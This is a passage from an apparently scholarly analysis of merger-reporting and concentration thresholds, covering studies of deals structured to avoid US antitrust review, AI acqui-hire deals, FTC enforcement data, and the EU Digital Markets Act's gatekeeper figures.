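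The table only partly supports the way the guidelines use the level. Where the change exceeded 200 points, prices rose by similar amounts at every level, although the 2.7 figure comes from only 38 observations. The level made more difference for changes of 100 to 200 points, which the 2023 presumption covers only in concentrated markets or when the merged firm has more than 30 percent of the market. It also mattered for changes below 100, which the presumption never covers.

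## Natural experiments at merger-reporting thresholds

The US duty to report large mergers offers better evidence of how companies plan their deals around a threshold than studies of completed mergers, which reveal little about this. Congress raised the main threshold abruptly in 2001, and it has risen almost every year since 2005, so researchers can compare deals before and after a change or just above and below the threshold.

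### The 2001 amendment

Before 2001, companies had to report most deals worth more than $10 million to $15 million. In February 2001, an amendment to the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act raised the reporting threshold to $50 million. The amendment did not change the test in section 7 of the Clayton Act for whether a merger is lawful. The agencies could still challenge a $30 million merger between rivals on the same grounds, but the companies no longer had to notify them in advance.

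Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, treated the amendment as a natural experiment, meaning an outside event that affects some cases and leaves similar ones alone. One group consisted of newly exempt deals, which companies had to report only before 2001. The other consisted of deals large enough to need reporting throughout. Within each group, Wollmann separated mergers between companies in the same industry from all other mergers, since competitors have more reason to fear a review. The estimate takes the change after 2001 in each of the four resulting categories:

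effect = (same-industry − other, newly exempt) − (same-industry − other, always reportable)

The subtraction inside each bracket removes anything that affected all deals of that size, such as cheaper credit. Subtracting the second bracket removes anything that encouraged same-industry mergers of every size. Suppose same-industry mergers rose by 20 percent among the newly exempt deals while other mergers fell by 5 percent, a gap of 25 percentage points. If the gap among the larger deals was 2 points, the estimated effect of the exemption would be 23 points.

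Investigations of newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"* (2018) puts the rise at 324 mergers a year, about a tenth of all mergers in an average year of the sample. The estimate hardly changed when Wollmann left out software companies, or when he dropped every deal above $150 million to make the comparison group closer in size. The count of investigations is less solid because, for deals outside the reporting system, he had only the Justice Department's figure, which he doubled to allow for the FTC.

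Few of the 324 extra mergers can be ones that the agencies would previously have stopped, because from 1994 to 2011 the two agencies together took only 825 formal actions against mergers of every size, or about 46 a year. Most must therefore be mergers that companies would not have attempted if they had expected a review. The theory of commitment predicts this effect, which counts of lawsuits do not measure.

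Wollmann estimated that the target companies in these extra mergers accounted for about $53 billion of output over ten years. That figure excludes deals with unpublished prices, which made up about 60 percent of US mergers between 1994 and 2011, according to Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*. Among those deals, too, same-industry mergers rose relative to other mergers after 2001. The number of deals with unpublished prices also rose by nearly half relative to deals with published prices.

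If the agencies learn about small deals from the news, companies that want to avoid antitrust scrutiny have a reason to keep those deals quiet. Barrios and Wollmann (2022), in *A New Era of Midnight Mergers*, tested this using a securities rule that made public companies promptly announce any purchase worth at least 10 percent of their assets. Just above that threshold, announcements jumped and the share of same-industry deals fell by 11 percent. The share did not fall at the threshold for deals that companies had to report to the agencies anyway. This is what one would expect if companies were worried about antitrust officials rather than investors or journalists.

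### Whether the extra mergers did harm

Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepted that the amendment had increased merger activity but disputed the inference that it had reduced competition. Wollmann identified competitors by four-digit industry codes, which usually cover far more than the markets at issue in antitrust cases. For example, two funeral homes a thousand miles apart share a code but don't compete. Stapp cites a review of 80 US cartel indictments, 52 of which concerned markets less than a hundredth the size of the industry with the matching code. Some of the extra deals may also have been harmless mergers that companies had put off because of the cost of a review or the risk of a mistaken challenge.

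The objection about codes means that 324 overstates the number of mergers between real rivals, but it does not explain why the gap opened in 2001 and only among newly exempt deals. Stapp is right, though, that choosing a threshold requires an estimate of both the harm and what the exemption saves. Wollmann wrote much the same in the original paper.

A later paper, *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, compares acquisitions over the two decades after the amendment in industries that were more and less exposed to it. In the more exposed industries, recorded acquisitions shifted towards same-industry deals and repeat buyers, as Wollmann's results would suggest. They also shifted towards larger deals, which is harder to explain by firms rushing to use the new exemption. The patterns differed sharply between goods and services.

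### Dialysis clinics

Wollmann measured harm in the dialysis industry, where markets are small and records are good. Patients with kidney failure need dialysis several times a week, so they use clinics near home. A local market might contain two clinics worth $3 million to $5 million each. If each treats half the patients and one buys the other, the HHI rises by 5,000 points to 10,000, far beyond any threshold in the merger guidelines, but the deal is much too small to require reporting.

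In *How to Get Away with Merger*, Wollmann followed about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017, of which companies had to report only around half. When a reported purchase would have made a local market highly concentrated, the FTC required the buyer to sell the clinic in close to 90 percent of cases. For purchases exempt from reporting, the rate stayed near zero, even when one company ended up with every clinic in the area. Other things equal, exemption cut the likelihood of enforcement by about 90 percent.

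Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, sets most dialysis prices, so clinics compete for patients mainly on quality. After exempt purchases that raised the local HHI by more than about 500 points, the death rate rose by 2 percentage points from a base of 14 percent, or about a seventh, relative to other purchases. The share of patients hospitalised rose by 4 points from 64 percent. Both measures adjust for how ill the patients were and had been stable before the purchases.

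Wollmann then used a model of the industry to estimate the effect of requiring companies to report every purchase. The estimated benefits were about $2.1 billion, mostly from longer lives, while the extra work for the agencies would have cost about $10 million. The agencies' cost is low partly because the requirement would have deterred companies from proposing many of the purchases. The $10 million excludes the companies' own reporting costs, but even at $100,000 for each of roughly 2,000 exempt purchases, those would have totaled $200 million, about a tenth of the benefits.

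This is the strongest evidence that a reporting threshold can hide serious harm, but it comes from an industry with unusually small markets, fixed prices and patients who cannot travel far. Hospitals, vets and funeral homes share some of these features, while an industry with a few large firms selling worldwide has hardly any of them.

### Deals just below the line

Researchers look for deals that companies have altered to fit under the threshold. They use the number of deals somewhat further from the threshold to estimate how many would fall just below it if it had no effect, then compare that estimate with the actual number. An excess just below the threshold is called bunching.

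Deal prices cluster at round numbers, which can be mistaken for companies pricing deals to avoid reporting. Wollmann counted 293 deals at exactly $50 million, the 2001 threshold, compared with 5 to 10 in each neighbouring $100,000 band. He also counted 200 at exactly $45 million, where the law had no threshold. He concluded that the 2001 threshold was a poor place to test for manipulation by counting nearby deals. Nor did he expect companies to manipulate prices, because the law forbids it.

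Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40 percent more deals than expected just below the merger-reporting thresholds. Many companies apparently structure deals to avoid reporting them. In a summary of the same title on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they explain that the excess moved each year with the new threshold, which a preference for round numbers would not produce. They found no excess among hotel and property deals, which are exempt at any size, and none below the following year's threshold.

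Buyers seem to have used contract terms to stay below the threshold. Deals just below it more often included an earnout, a part of the price that depends on how the business performs later. Suppose a buyer in 2026 pays $120 million upfront and promises up to $30 million more if sales reach a target. If the buyer can justify valuing that promise at $13 million rather than $15 million, the deal counts as $133 million and stays under the $133.9 million threshold. Sellers in the deals just below the threshold accepted lower prices in return for other benefits, such as a job for the chief executive or better protection against later claims.

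Some of these companies may just have wanted to avoid the filing fee and the waiting period, but that would not explain why the deals were more common between companies in the same industry and state, or in concentrated industries. The share prices of the buyers' rivals rose when the deals became public, and product prices rose afterwards. If the mergers had mainly made the buyers more efficient, their rivals should have been worse off.

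### Drug projects that ended after a purchase

A company may buy a competing product to shut it down. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies. They classed a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same kind of condition by the same biological mechanism. Development was 23.4 percent less likely to continue after an overlapping purchase than after a non-overlapping one. The difference was concentrated where few other drugs competed and where the buyer's own patent had years to run, since a new rival would cost the buyer most there.

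A young drug company rarely has enough assets to meet the size-of-person test, so the relevant threshold is the higher one, set at $200 million in 2001 and now $535.5 million. Among purchases within 5 percent of that threshold, those involving overlapping projects bunched just below it, while others did not.

| Deals near the reporting threshold | Drug reached the market | Project discontinued |
|---|---|---|
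| Just below | 1.8% | 94.6% |
| Just above | 9.1% | 83.3% |

To check whether cheaper projects were simply worse, Cunningham and colleagues repeated the comparison at a made-up threshold based on $150 million and found no significant difference. They estimate that between 5.3 and 7.4 percent of the acquisitions in their sample were "killer acquisitions", which buyers made to end the project.

Nobody can observe that motive directly. *Killing Innovation*, an article in a Yale law journal, discusses other reasons for dropping an overlapping drug, including problems that affect a whole class of drugs, and concludes that the evidence so far does not establish much harm to consumers. Economists Incorporated's *"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry* disputes the definition of overlap. Cunningham and colleagues themselves call the effect on overall welfare ambiguous, because the hope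 of selling to a large company encourages people to start drug projects.

### Targets whose price is public

Bunching makes it hard to compare deals on either side of a threshold, because companies that squeeze a deal under it may differ from those that don't. In *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025) avoided this problem by studying publicly listed targets, whose market value is hard to disguise. These deals did not bunch. They compared 483 mergers up to $50 million below the threshold with 469 up to $50 million above it.

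Compared with reported mergers, unreported ones led to 14 percent less research spending, 34 percent fewer patents and 8.4 percent less capital investment by the merged firms. Buyers were about 21 percentage points more likely to close the target's sites within three years. Competitors also cut their research, although their profits rose. Aggarwal and Baxamusa got similar results from a narrower comparison of 201 mergers within $10 million of the reporting threshold, and from the change in 2001.

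It is not obvious why the reporting duty should matter so much here, since takeovers of listed companies are public news and the agencies could have found out about every one of these deals without a filing. Aggarwal and Baxamusa suggest that a filing draws lasting attention to the buyer, which then behaves more carefully. They may be right, but the narrow sample is small for effects of this size. They concede that they cannot tell whether the lost investment would have been worthwhile.

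### Licences and hiring in the AI industry

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act applies to purchases of voting shares and assets. Some of the largest recent AI deals formally involved neither. In a reverse acqui-hire, a large company hires a smaller one's leading staff and pays for a licence to its technology, but leaves the smaller company in existence. FTC rules treat some exclusive licences as purchases of assets. A non-exclusive licence, which lets the owner license the same technology to others, ordinarily doesn't count, and neither does hiring people.

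Microsoft used this structure in March 2024, when it hired two founders and most of the staff of Inflection, a developer of chatbots, and licensed its models for a reported $650 million. That was several times the US reporting threshold, but Microsoft did not file, and the FTC reportedly began to examine whether it should have. European authorities looked at the substance of the deal and came to different results:

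- The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that the team and the licence together amounted to a merger it could review, and cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor.
- The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but Inflection's turnover was too small for EU review, and it dropped the matter after national authorities withdrew their requests for it to step in.
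- Germany's Federal Cartel Office reached the same view in November 2024, but found that Inflection had done too little business in Germany for German law to apply.

In August 2024 Google rehired the founders of Character.AI, another chatbot company, along with part of its research team, and took a non-exclusive licence in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. The press reported in May 2025 that the Justice Department was examining the deal. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired Scale's chief executive. The shares carried no votes, and only voting shares count towards the reporting threshold.

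The Justice Department went further over Nvidia's deal with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other executives. Reuters puts the price at $17 billion, and Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia's $20 Billion Groq Deal Queried by Warren, Blumenthal* (2026) puts it at $20 billion. Either price is more than a hundred times the 2026 reporting threshold. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) points out that Nvidia made a similar deal three months earlier with Enfabrica, which makes chip connections.

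By September 2026 the Justice Department had sent Nvidia a formal demand for information about whether it had structured its Groq deal to avoid review. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, explains that a case would be difficult because the government would have to argue that the arrangement worked as a merger even though Groq still exists and can license its technology to others. A fine is possible, but the department is unlikely to make Nvidia undo the deal. Nvidia defends the deal as good for innovation and consumers.

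The agencies already have a rule against devices for avoiding a filing, but A&O Shearman's *The HSR rollercoaster* notes that they have rarely used it. When the agencies requested comments on the filing form in March 2026, the request also covered such deals, citing "an uptick in business transactions that parties are not reporting" (quoted in Willkie, *FTC and DOJ Launch Joint Public Inquiry into HSR Act Premerger Notification*, 2026). The FTC told a court that it expected to propose new rules by the end of the year. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) warns that a definition wide enough to catch these deals might also catch many ordinary licences and job offers.

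None of the threshold studies covers this kind of deal, and the findings on drugs transfer poorly to it. Only 22 percent of the inventors at acquired drug companies moved to the buyer, whereas buyers in the AI deals mainly wanted the people. An AI deal may still remove an independent competitor, but the research often continues under another company's name.

### Repairs

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. Aggarwal and Baxamusa also suggest making competitors report mergers of any size, or requiring reports in industries above some level of concentration. Either rule would cover the dialysis clinic mergers, but companies would have to define a market before they knew whether they had to file. Several US states have instead created their own notice programmes for health-care mergers. Washington and Colorado also require companies in any industry to send the state a copy of their federal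 filing, but this doesn't cover deals that need no federal filing.

Germany and Austria had the opposite problem from the United States. Their thresholds depended on turnover, so they missed expensive purchases of companies with little revenue, such as Facebook's $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp in 2014. In 2017 both countries added a test based on the value of the deal, set at €400 million in Germany and €200 million in Austria. The target must also have substantial activity in the country, a condition that Inflection did not meet. This excludes deals with no local effect, but applying it requires judgement. A deal-value test would also miss the purchase of a clinic worth $4 million.

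Other authorities have kept their thresholds and added a power to call in deals below them. The European Commission tried to gain such a power without new legislation. In 2021 it began encouraging national authorities to refer deals that met neither its thresholds nor their own. It used such referrals to review the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a cancer-testing company with no European revenue. The EU's highest court ruled in September 2024 that a national authority cannot refer a deal it has no power to review itself. The national requests over Inflection lapsed as a result.

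Countries such as Italy and Denmark have given their authorities that power by statute. Italy used it in 2024 to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli software company, to the Commission. The Commission approved the deal, and Nvidia challenged the referral in court. Call-in powers make bunching less useful, because the authority can still review a deal just under the threshold. They also restore the discretion that a fixed threshold removes, and an authority can only call in deals it has heard about.

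The DMA deals with that last difficulty by attaching the duty to the buyer. Under Article 14, a gatekeeper must tell the Commission about any planned merger with another provider of digital services before completing it, however small the target. The Commission passes the information to national authorities, which can use whatever powers they have. The DMA does not require the gatekeeper to get approval or wait for an answer. The duty covers only what EU law regards as a merger, so a gatekeeper that licenses a rival's models and hires its engineers must first decide whether the deal counts as one.

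## Enforcement and court records under the US presumption

Once the US agencies learn of a merger, through a filing or otherwise, they must decide whether to challenge it. Companies can use the HHI thresholds to predict that decision only if the agencies usually challenge mergers that exceed them and judges usually agree.

### What the FTC did after second requests

From fiscal 1996 to 2011, the FTC issued second requests in 464 merger investigations. The FTC's *Horizontal Merger Investigation Data* (2013) covers 264 of them, in which the main concern was a merger between direct competitors and the staff had gathered full evidence on market structure. One merger can affect many markets, as when two supermarket chains both have shops in dozens of towns, so the staff counted markets rather than mergers. They had usable HHI figures for 1,359 markets and recorded whether the FTC sought relief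 or closed the matter in each. They counted it as relief if the companies abandoned the merger after a full investigation.

For nearly all of this period, the published presumption applied above an HHI of 1,800 and a change of 100. The FTC sought relief in 995 (83 percent) of the 1,204 markets that reached both figures. It closed its investigations of the other 209, almost always without conditions. The table covers every market with an HHI of at least 1,800.

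| Change in HHI | FTC sought relief | FTC closed the matter | Share with relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | 4 | 11 | 27% |
| 100–199 | 21 | 16 | 57% |
| 200–299 | 33 | 24 | 58% |
| 300–499 | 78 | 36 | 68% |
| 500–799 | 145 | 49 | 75% |
| 800–1,199 | 147 | 39 | 79% |
| 1,200–2,499 | 278 | 38 | 88% |
| 2,500 or more | 293 | 7 | 98% |

The enforcement rate climbs gradually above 100 points. The FTC acted against only slightly more than half of the mergers that added 150 points, even though it had thought them worth a second request. Mergers that never received a second request are missing from the data, so the FTC probably acted on fewer than 83 percent of all mergers above the thresholds. The data also leave out 86 filings that companies withdrew during an investigation, some presumably because they expected to lose.

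The FTC treated oil much more strictly than other industries, which the average does not show. The next table covers markets with a change of at least 100 points and separates oil from the rest.

| Industry | Relief where HHI was 1,800–2,399 | Relief where HHI was 2,400 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | 81 of 98 (83%) | 76 of 82 (93%) |
| All others | 20 of 69 (29%) | 818 of 955 (86%) |

Outside the oil industry, the FTC closed most of the cases with an HHI between 1,800 and 2,400 that were presumed harmful under its own guidelines. It went beyond the guidelines only in oil, where it sought relief in 56 markets with an HHI below 1,800.

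These figures support the agencies' explanation that they raised the thresholds in 2010 to match their existing practice. In *Market Mayhem*, a history of the guidelines, the retired antitrust lawyer Jacobson (2026) recalls that many mergers well above the old thresholds had gone unchallenged and that practitioners had come to regard them as unreliable. In 2006 the agencies had to publish a commentary to explain how they actually decided cases.

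For investigations that involved three markets or fewer, the FTC's staff also recorded evidence on ease of entry and customer complaints. The FTC closed its investigations of all 45 markets that staff judged easy for new competitors to enter, including ten with an HHI above 5,000. Where staff judged entry difficult, it sought relief in 175 of 213 markets. Customer complaints mattered almost as much. Among markets with an HHI from 5,000 to 6,999, the FTC acted in 31 of the 32 where customers had made strong, credible complaints, but in only 11 of the 22 where they had not.

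The staff made these judgements in memos advising the commission whether to act, so a finding of easy entry may partly reflect a decision to recommend closing the case. Even so, the data are hard to reconcile with an agency that simply followed a numerical threshold. Concentration made a challenge more likely, and officials then looked for reasons to drop the case.

### The steps of a court case

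If the agency sues and proves a relevant market, high HHI figures can be enough to establish the presumption. Section 7 prohibits mergers that "may" lessen competition, so courts have accepted a reasonable probability of harm rather than requiring certainty.

The companies then have to produce evidence in reply. Two decisions after the Philadelphia bank case made this easier. In one, *United States v. General Dynamics* (1974), the government relied on coal companies' shares of past production. The Supreme Court found those shares misleading and let the merger stand, because one of the companies had already committed most of its reserves under long-term contracts and had little coal left to offer new customers.

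In *United States v. Baker Hughes* (1990), a federal appeals court considered a merger between makers of underground drilling rigs. The government argued that the companies had to prove that new competitors would enter quickly and effectively. The court disagreed and let them use any evidence that cast doubt on the government's prediction. It reasoned that requiring more would in practice force the companies to prove their merger lawful, although the law leaves the burden of persuasion with the government. The court also said that the companies need more evidence when the government's figures are stronger, a sliding scale that the US submission to the OECD still cites.

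If the companies produce enough evidence against the presumption, the government must add to its case. It might use internal documents in which managers predict higher prices, or an economist's estimate of the increase. The judge then weighs all the evidence together.

The FTC's suit against Tapestry illustrates the sequence. Tapestry, which owns the handbag brands Coach and Kate Spade, had agreed to buy Capri, the owner of Michael Kors. The FTC alleged a market for "accessible luxury" handbags, priced between mass-market bags and those of the most expensive fashion houses. The court accepted this market in October 2024, after applying the hypothetical monopolist test and a list of practical signs from the Supreme Court's 1962 *Brown Shoe* decision. These include whether the industry recognises a separate market and whether the products have distinct customers and prices.

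In that market, the merged company would have had about 59 percent of sales. The HHI would have risen by 1,499 points, from 2,147 to 3,646, which implies the two companies had shares of roughly 40 and 19 percent. The judge held that these figures created a strong presumption of harm. The companies' evidence did not overcome that presumption, and the court issued a preliminary injunction. The companies abandoned the merger soon afterwards.

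According to Jacobson, the trial judge's decision in a merger case is usually final in practice because companies rarely want to hold a deal open through years of appeals. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the substance of a merger case since 1975.

In the handbag case, the choice of market also appears to have mattered far more than the choice between the 2010 and 2023 thresholds. If the court had added enough other bags to double the size of the market, both shares would have halved, and the merger would still have added about 375 points. The market would have had to be 2.7 times as large to bring the change below the 2010 threshold of 200, and 3.9 times as large to bring it below the 2023 threshold of 100. The agencies' revision could therefore have affected the result only if the right market was between those two sizes.

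### Cases the government lost

In June 2024, a judge refused the FTC an injunction to stop Novant, a North Carolina hospital company, from buying two hospitals from Community Health Systems, even though experts for both sides had calculated HHI figures above the 2010 and 2023 thresholds. He accepted evidence that the main hospital was in decline and would probably get weaker without a buyer, so its existing share overstated the competition that patients would lose. A similar argument had succeeded in *General Dynamics*. An appeals court then halted the purchase while the FTC appealed, and the companies abandoned it. The appeals court vacated the judge's opinion because there was nothing left to decide.

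The FTC lost a much larger case over how to define the market. It had sued to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, alleging that the company, now Meta, monopolised "personal social networking services". The merger presumption did not apply because this was a monopolisation case, but the FTC still had to show a market in which Meta's share was very large. Its market excluded TikTok and YouTube. In 2024 the judge let the case go to trial on that definition, with some scepticism. In 2025, after the trial, he concluded that people used both services as reasonable substitutes for Facebook and Instagram, and that Meta was not a monopolist once they were included.

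The usual test, whether a monopolist would raise its price by 5 percent, was hard to apply in that case because the services are free to users. An analyst could in principle consider a small drop in quality instead, but few courts have been willing to try this. The judge relied largely on the practical signs from *Brown Shoe*, which leave more room for argument.

Jacobson considers market definition often decisive and thinks the 2023 guidelines gave the agencies too much freedom over it. The guidelines list four methods, with the hypothetical monopolist test last. Two of the others rely on direct evidence, either of substantial competition between the merging firms or of market power. The agencies also dropped the principle, which they had held in some form since 1984, that they would normally use the smallest market that passes the hypothetical monopolist test. Jacobson rightly objects to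 the direct methods because proof that two firms compete hard doesn't show how many others compete with them, and nobody can calculate an HHI without including those others. By his count, though, courts had not used either direct method by 2026. They continued to use the hypothetical monopolist test and *Brown Shoe*, and sometimes accepted very narrow markets. One private lawsuit went to trial with the market defined as flea and tick treatments based on a single chemical and sold to wholesalers.

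### Whether the 2023 numbers have decided anything

Judges have often cited the 2023 guidelines, but the lower thresholds had not changed a result by late 2025. In *Considering Judicial Treatment Of The 2023 Merger Guidelines*, Quillian and Nabili (2025) reviewed the written opinions and found no fully litigated government case that met the 2023 presumption but not the 2010 one. The handbag and hospital mergers exceeded both sets of thresholds, as did Kroger's proposed purchase of the supermarket chain Albertsons, which a court blocked in December 2024 after finding unlawful concentration in numerous local markets under either version. Jacobson goes further and argues that the government's recent wins and losses would all have been the same if the agencies had never issued the 2023 guidelines.

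The judge in the handbag case endorsed the new thresholds, calling them "persuasive" and the 2010 ones "an outlier". The US submission to the OECD relies on this when it claims that courts consistently endorse the thresholds. But the merger exceeded the threshold fifteen times over, so the judge risked little by endorsing it. A merger that adds 150 points would be a much better test. The agencies have either avoided bringing such a case or not found one worth bringing.

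The numbers may still matter outside court. The agencies investigate far more mergers than they litigate, and some companies may never propose a deal they expect to fall under the presumption. Quillian and Nabili note that much of the original concern about the guidelines focused on these effects, which written opinions cannot reveal.

Defenders of the 2023 numbers regard them as a return to settled law. Courts had cited the 1,800 and 100 figures for decades, and no precedent had changed when the agencies raised the thresholds in 2010. Joseph Farrell, who had championed the 2010 guidelines as the FTC's chief economist, told the agencies in 2023 that he favoured a strong presumption based on concentration. Defenders also point to coordination. In 2008 the brewers SABMiller and Molson Coors combined their US businesses, after the Justice Department had concluded that cost savings would help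 them compete against the market leader, Anheuser-Busch. Miller and Weinberg later found that prices rose by 6 to 8 percent at both the merged company and Anheuser-Busch. A strict presumption would have put the burden on the brewers to explain why prices would not rise in this way.

Critics argue that the thresholds cover too many mergers. Gregory Werden, an economist, told the agencies that 100 points is an insignificant increase because it moves a market only 1 percent of the way to monopoly. Daniel Francis, a law professor, objected that the separate 30 percent test measures one firm's share and has little to do with market concentration, though he was less troubled by it because courts had long accepted that figure. Jacobson sees the whole document as an attempt to discourage mergers, whatever their effect on competition. Quillian and Nabili add that judges used to defer to the guidelines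 partly because the guidelines reflected a consensus among antitrust specialists, whereas officials from a single party wrote the 2023 version.

The distance to monopoly does not measure harm, which weakens Werden's argument. Nocke and Whinston calculate that a merger that raises the HHI by 100 points can need cost savings of several percent to avoid harming customers. The FTC's own record supports a better criticism. When 1,800 was last the published threshold, the FTC closed most non-oil cases between 1,800 and 2,400, so companies have some reason to doubt that officials will enforce the presumption in that range now.

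### Changes of government and of mind

On February 18, 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office, the heads of both agencies told their staff that the guidelines remained in force, which kept the numerical thresholds in place. Many lawyers had expected the new administration to withdraw the guidelines, and a Republican FTC commissioner had spoken of undoing them. Andrew Ferguson, the head of the FTC, wanted to avoid constant rewriting, but he did not promise to keep every part or rule out a later revision.

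An administration can keep a threshold and still enforce it less. In July 2026 the Justice Department introduced faster review options, including the targeted second request, that affect how deeply it examines a merger but leave the HHI figures unchanged. The department can also settle cases. In January 2025 it sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying Juniper, a rival maker of wireless networks for businesses, alleging that the merged company and Cisco would together hold more than 70 percent of the US market. Shortly before the trial in mid-2025, it settled in exchange for the sale of a smaller business and a software licence. No guideline sets how much concentration a settlement must remove.

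States provide a partial check, because they can sue under the same statute. In *California v. American Stores* (1990), the Supreme Court allowed California to seek the break-up of a supermarket merger even though the FTC had already settled its own case. A group of state attorneys general also asked the court to let them contest the Juniper settlement. But a state has to prove its case with its own evidence. In 2024, Pennsylvania asked a judge to stop the new owner of a glassware plant from closing it. The judge cited the 2023 guidelines, applied the usual tests for the market, and declined.

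The FTC then lost much of its independence. Since 1935 the law had protected its commissioners from dismissal except for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump removed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without claiming any of these grounds. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the removal 6–3 and struck down the protection, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026). Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the opinion, distinguished the Federal Reserve from agencies like the FTC.

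The ruling did not change any threshold, but it weakens one remedy economists have proposed for broken commitments, which is to give the decision to an agency with a stricter goal than the government's. That remedy works only if the government cannot replace the agency's leaders when it dislikes a decision. Both agencies that enforce the presumption now answer to the president, as the Justice Department already did.

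### Europe's numbers point the other way

On December 7, 2026, the European Commission adopted new merger guidelines, the first major reform of its rules in more than 20 years. They apply to mergers notified after January 1, 2027, according to B.T.'s *EU åbner for større virksomhedsfusioner for at konkurrere globalt* (2026). The Commission wants to let European companies grow large enough to compete with American and Chinese ones. It will give more weight to long-term gains in innovation, investment and resilience, but will keep its power to block mergers that harm competition.

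The Commission uses concentration figures mainly to reassure companies. Mondaq's *A New Playbook for M&A in the EU* lists four safe harbours in the draft that the Commission published in April 2026:

- a combined market share below 25 percent
- a combined share below 50 percent, with a change in HHI below 150
- an HHI below 1,000 after the merger
- an HHI between 1,000 and 2,000, with a change below 250

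The first had not previously been a safe harbour in its own right. In the six-firm market, a merger of the two 10 percent firms would qualify because their combined share would be 20 percent. It would have missed the HHI safe harbours in the 2004 guidelines, because the HHI would be 2,050 and the change 200. The US agencies would presume the same merger unlawful.

Jacobson explains that the Justice Department issued the first American merger guidelines in 1968 to reassure businesses after the Supreme Court had condemned mergers between companies with tiny market shares. The department's staff opposed the guidelines because they did not want their discretion limited. The 2010 guidelines still described some mergers as unlikely to cause harm. The agencies removed those statements in 2023, leaving only the thresholds that trigger the presumption.

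European guidelines also have more legal force. According to Baker McKenzie's *European Union* (2026), the Commission must justify any departure from guidelines it has adopted. The Commission can block a merger without first going to court, but the companies can appeal, and an unexplained departure would give them a ground for doing so. The draft's safe harbours are only indicative, however, and the Commission may disregard them, especially in markets where innovation matters. During the consultation, Baker McKenzie expected companies to ask for clearer guidance on this point.

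### How firmly the presumption binds

The presumption does poorly on the four tests of a real precommitment. The companies and the agency can each calculate an HHI, but they often define the market differently, and nobody knows which figure counts until a judge decides. In Meta's case, that decision took five years.

Crossing a threshold also does not automatically lead to a challenge. In 2022 the American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, urged the agencies to treat the thresholds as "hard" guidance and signal that they would challenge every merger above them. The agencies did not do this. After some companies and lawyers worried that the 2023 draft implied an outright ban, the agencies added a statement that companies can rebut the presumption. This was consistent with the case law since *General Dynamics*, which allows any rebuttal evidence that a judge will accept.

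Officials can also change the numbers easily, though they have not always done so. The 1982 figures lasted 28 years, and by the end they no longer described how the agencies treated mergers just above them. Courts can hold the agencies to their published methods to some extent. In 1984 a federal appeals court refused to let the Justice Department argue that ease of entry was irrelevant if the department routinely considered it in its own reviews. This helps companies defend mergers but does not make an agency bring a case.

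The 1963 rule behind the numbers is much firmer, because a judge who finds undue concentration must require the companies to answer, whoever is president. But the rule fixes only an order of proof, and it applies only after an agency, a state or a private party has decided to sue.

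## The EU gatekeeper test and its record of designations

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Markets Act, does not have to define a relevant market or go to court before a company's duties begin. Those two steps make the US presumption hard to predict. Commission officials compare a few figures with fixed thresholds, and a company that meets all the thresholds must report itself.

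### The figures in Article 3

Article 3 of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) attaches figures to each of the three requirements for gatekeeper status:

| Requirement | Figures that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. The company must also provide the same core platform service in at least three member states. |
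| Important gateway between businesses and end users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| Entrenched and durable position | Both user figures met in each of the last three financial years |

The financial figures cover the whole corporate group, while the user figures cover a single service. That service must belong to one of ten categories: online intermediation (which includes marketplaces and app stores), search engines, social networks, video sharing, messaging, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing, and advertising sold by a company that also provides one of the others. The Commission lists the relevant services in its decision, and most of the duties apply only to them.

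Suppose a group with a market value of €90 billion and EU turnover of €2 billion runs a marketplace for used furniture in twelve member states. Its turnover is too low, but its market value is enough for the first requirement. The marketplace has these users in the EU:

| Year | Monthly end users | Yearly business users | Both thresholds met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 41 million | 9,000 | No |
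| 2024 | 46 million | 11,000 | Yes |
| 2025 | 52 million | 14,000 | Yes |
| 2026 | 55 million | 15,000 | Yes |

From the end of 2024, the law presumes that the marketplace is an important gateway. It presumes an entrenched position only from the end of 2026, when the marketplace has passed both user thresholds for three years in a row. The company then has two months, until the end of February 2027, to notify the Commission. The Commission must designate it within 45 working days of receiving complete information, so by early May, and the company has another six months to comply. Its duties therefore begin around November 2027, almost three years after the end of the first year in which it passed both thresholds.

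A company gains little by not notifying the Commission. If it also fails to answer a request for the figures, the Commission can designate it based on whatever information it has and fine it up to 1 percent of its worldwide turnover.

If a company meets the thresholds and has no good argument against the presumption, the Commission must designate it as a gatekeeper. The US agencies, by contrast, can decline to challenge a merger however far it exceeds the HHI thresholds.

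### Counting users and dividing services

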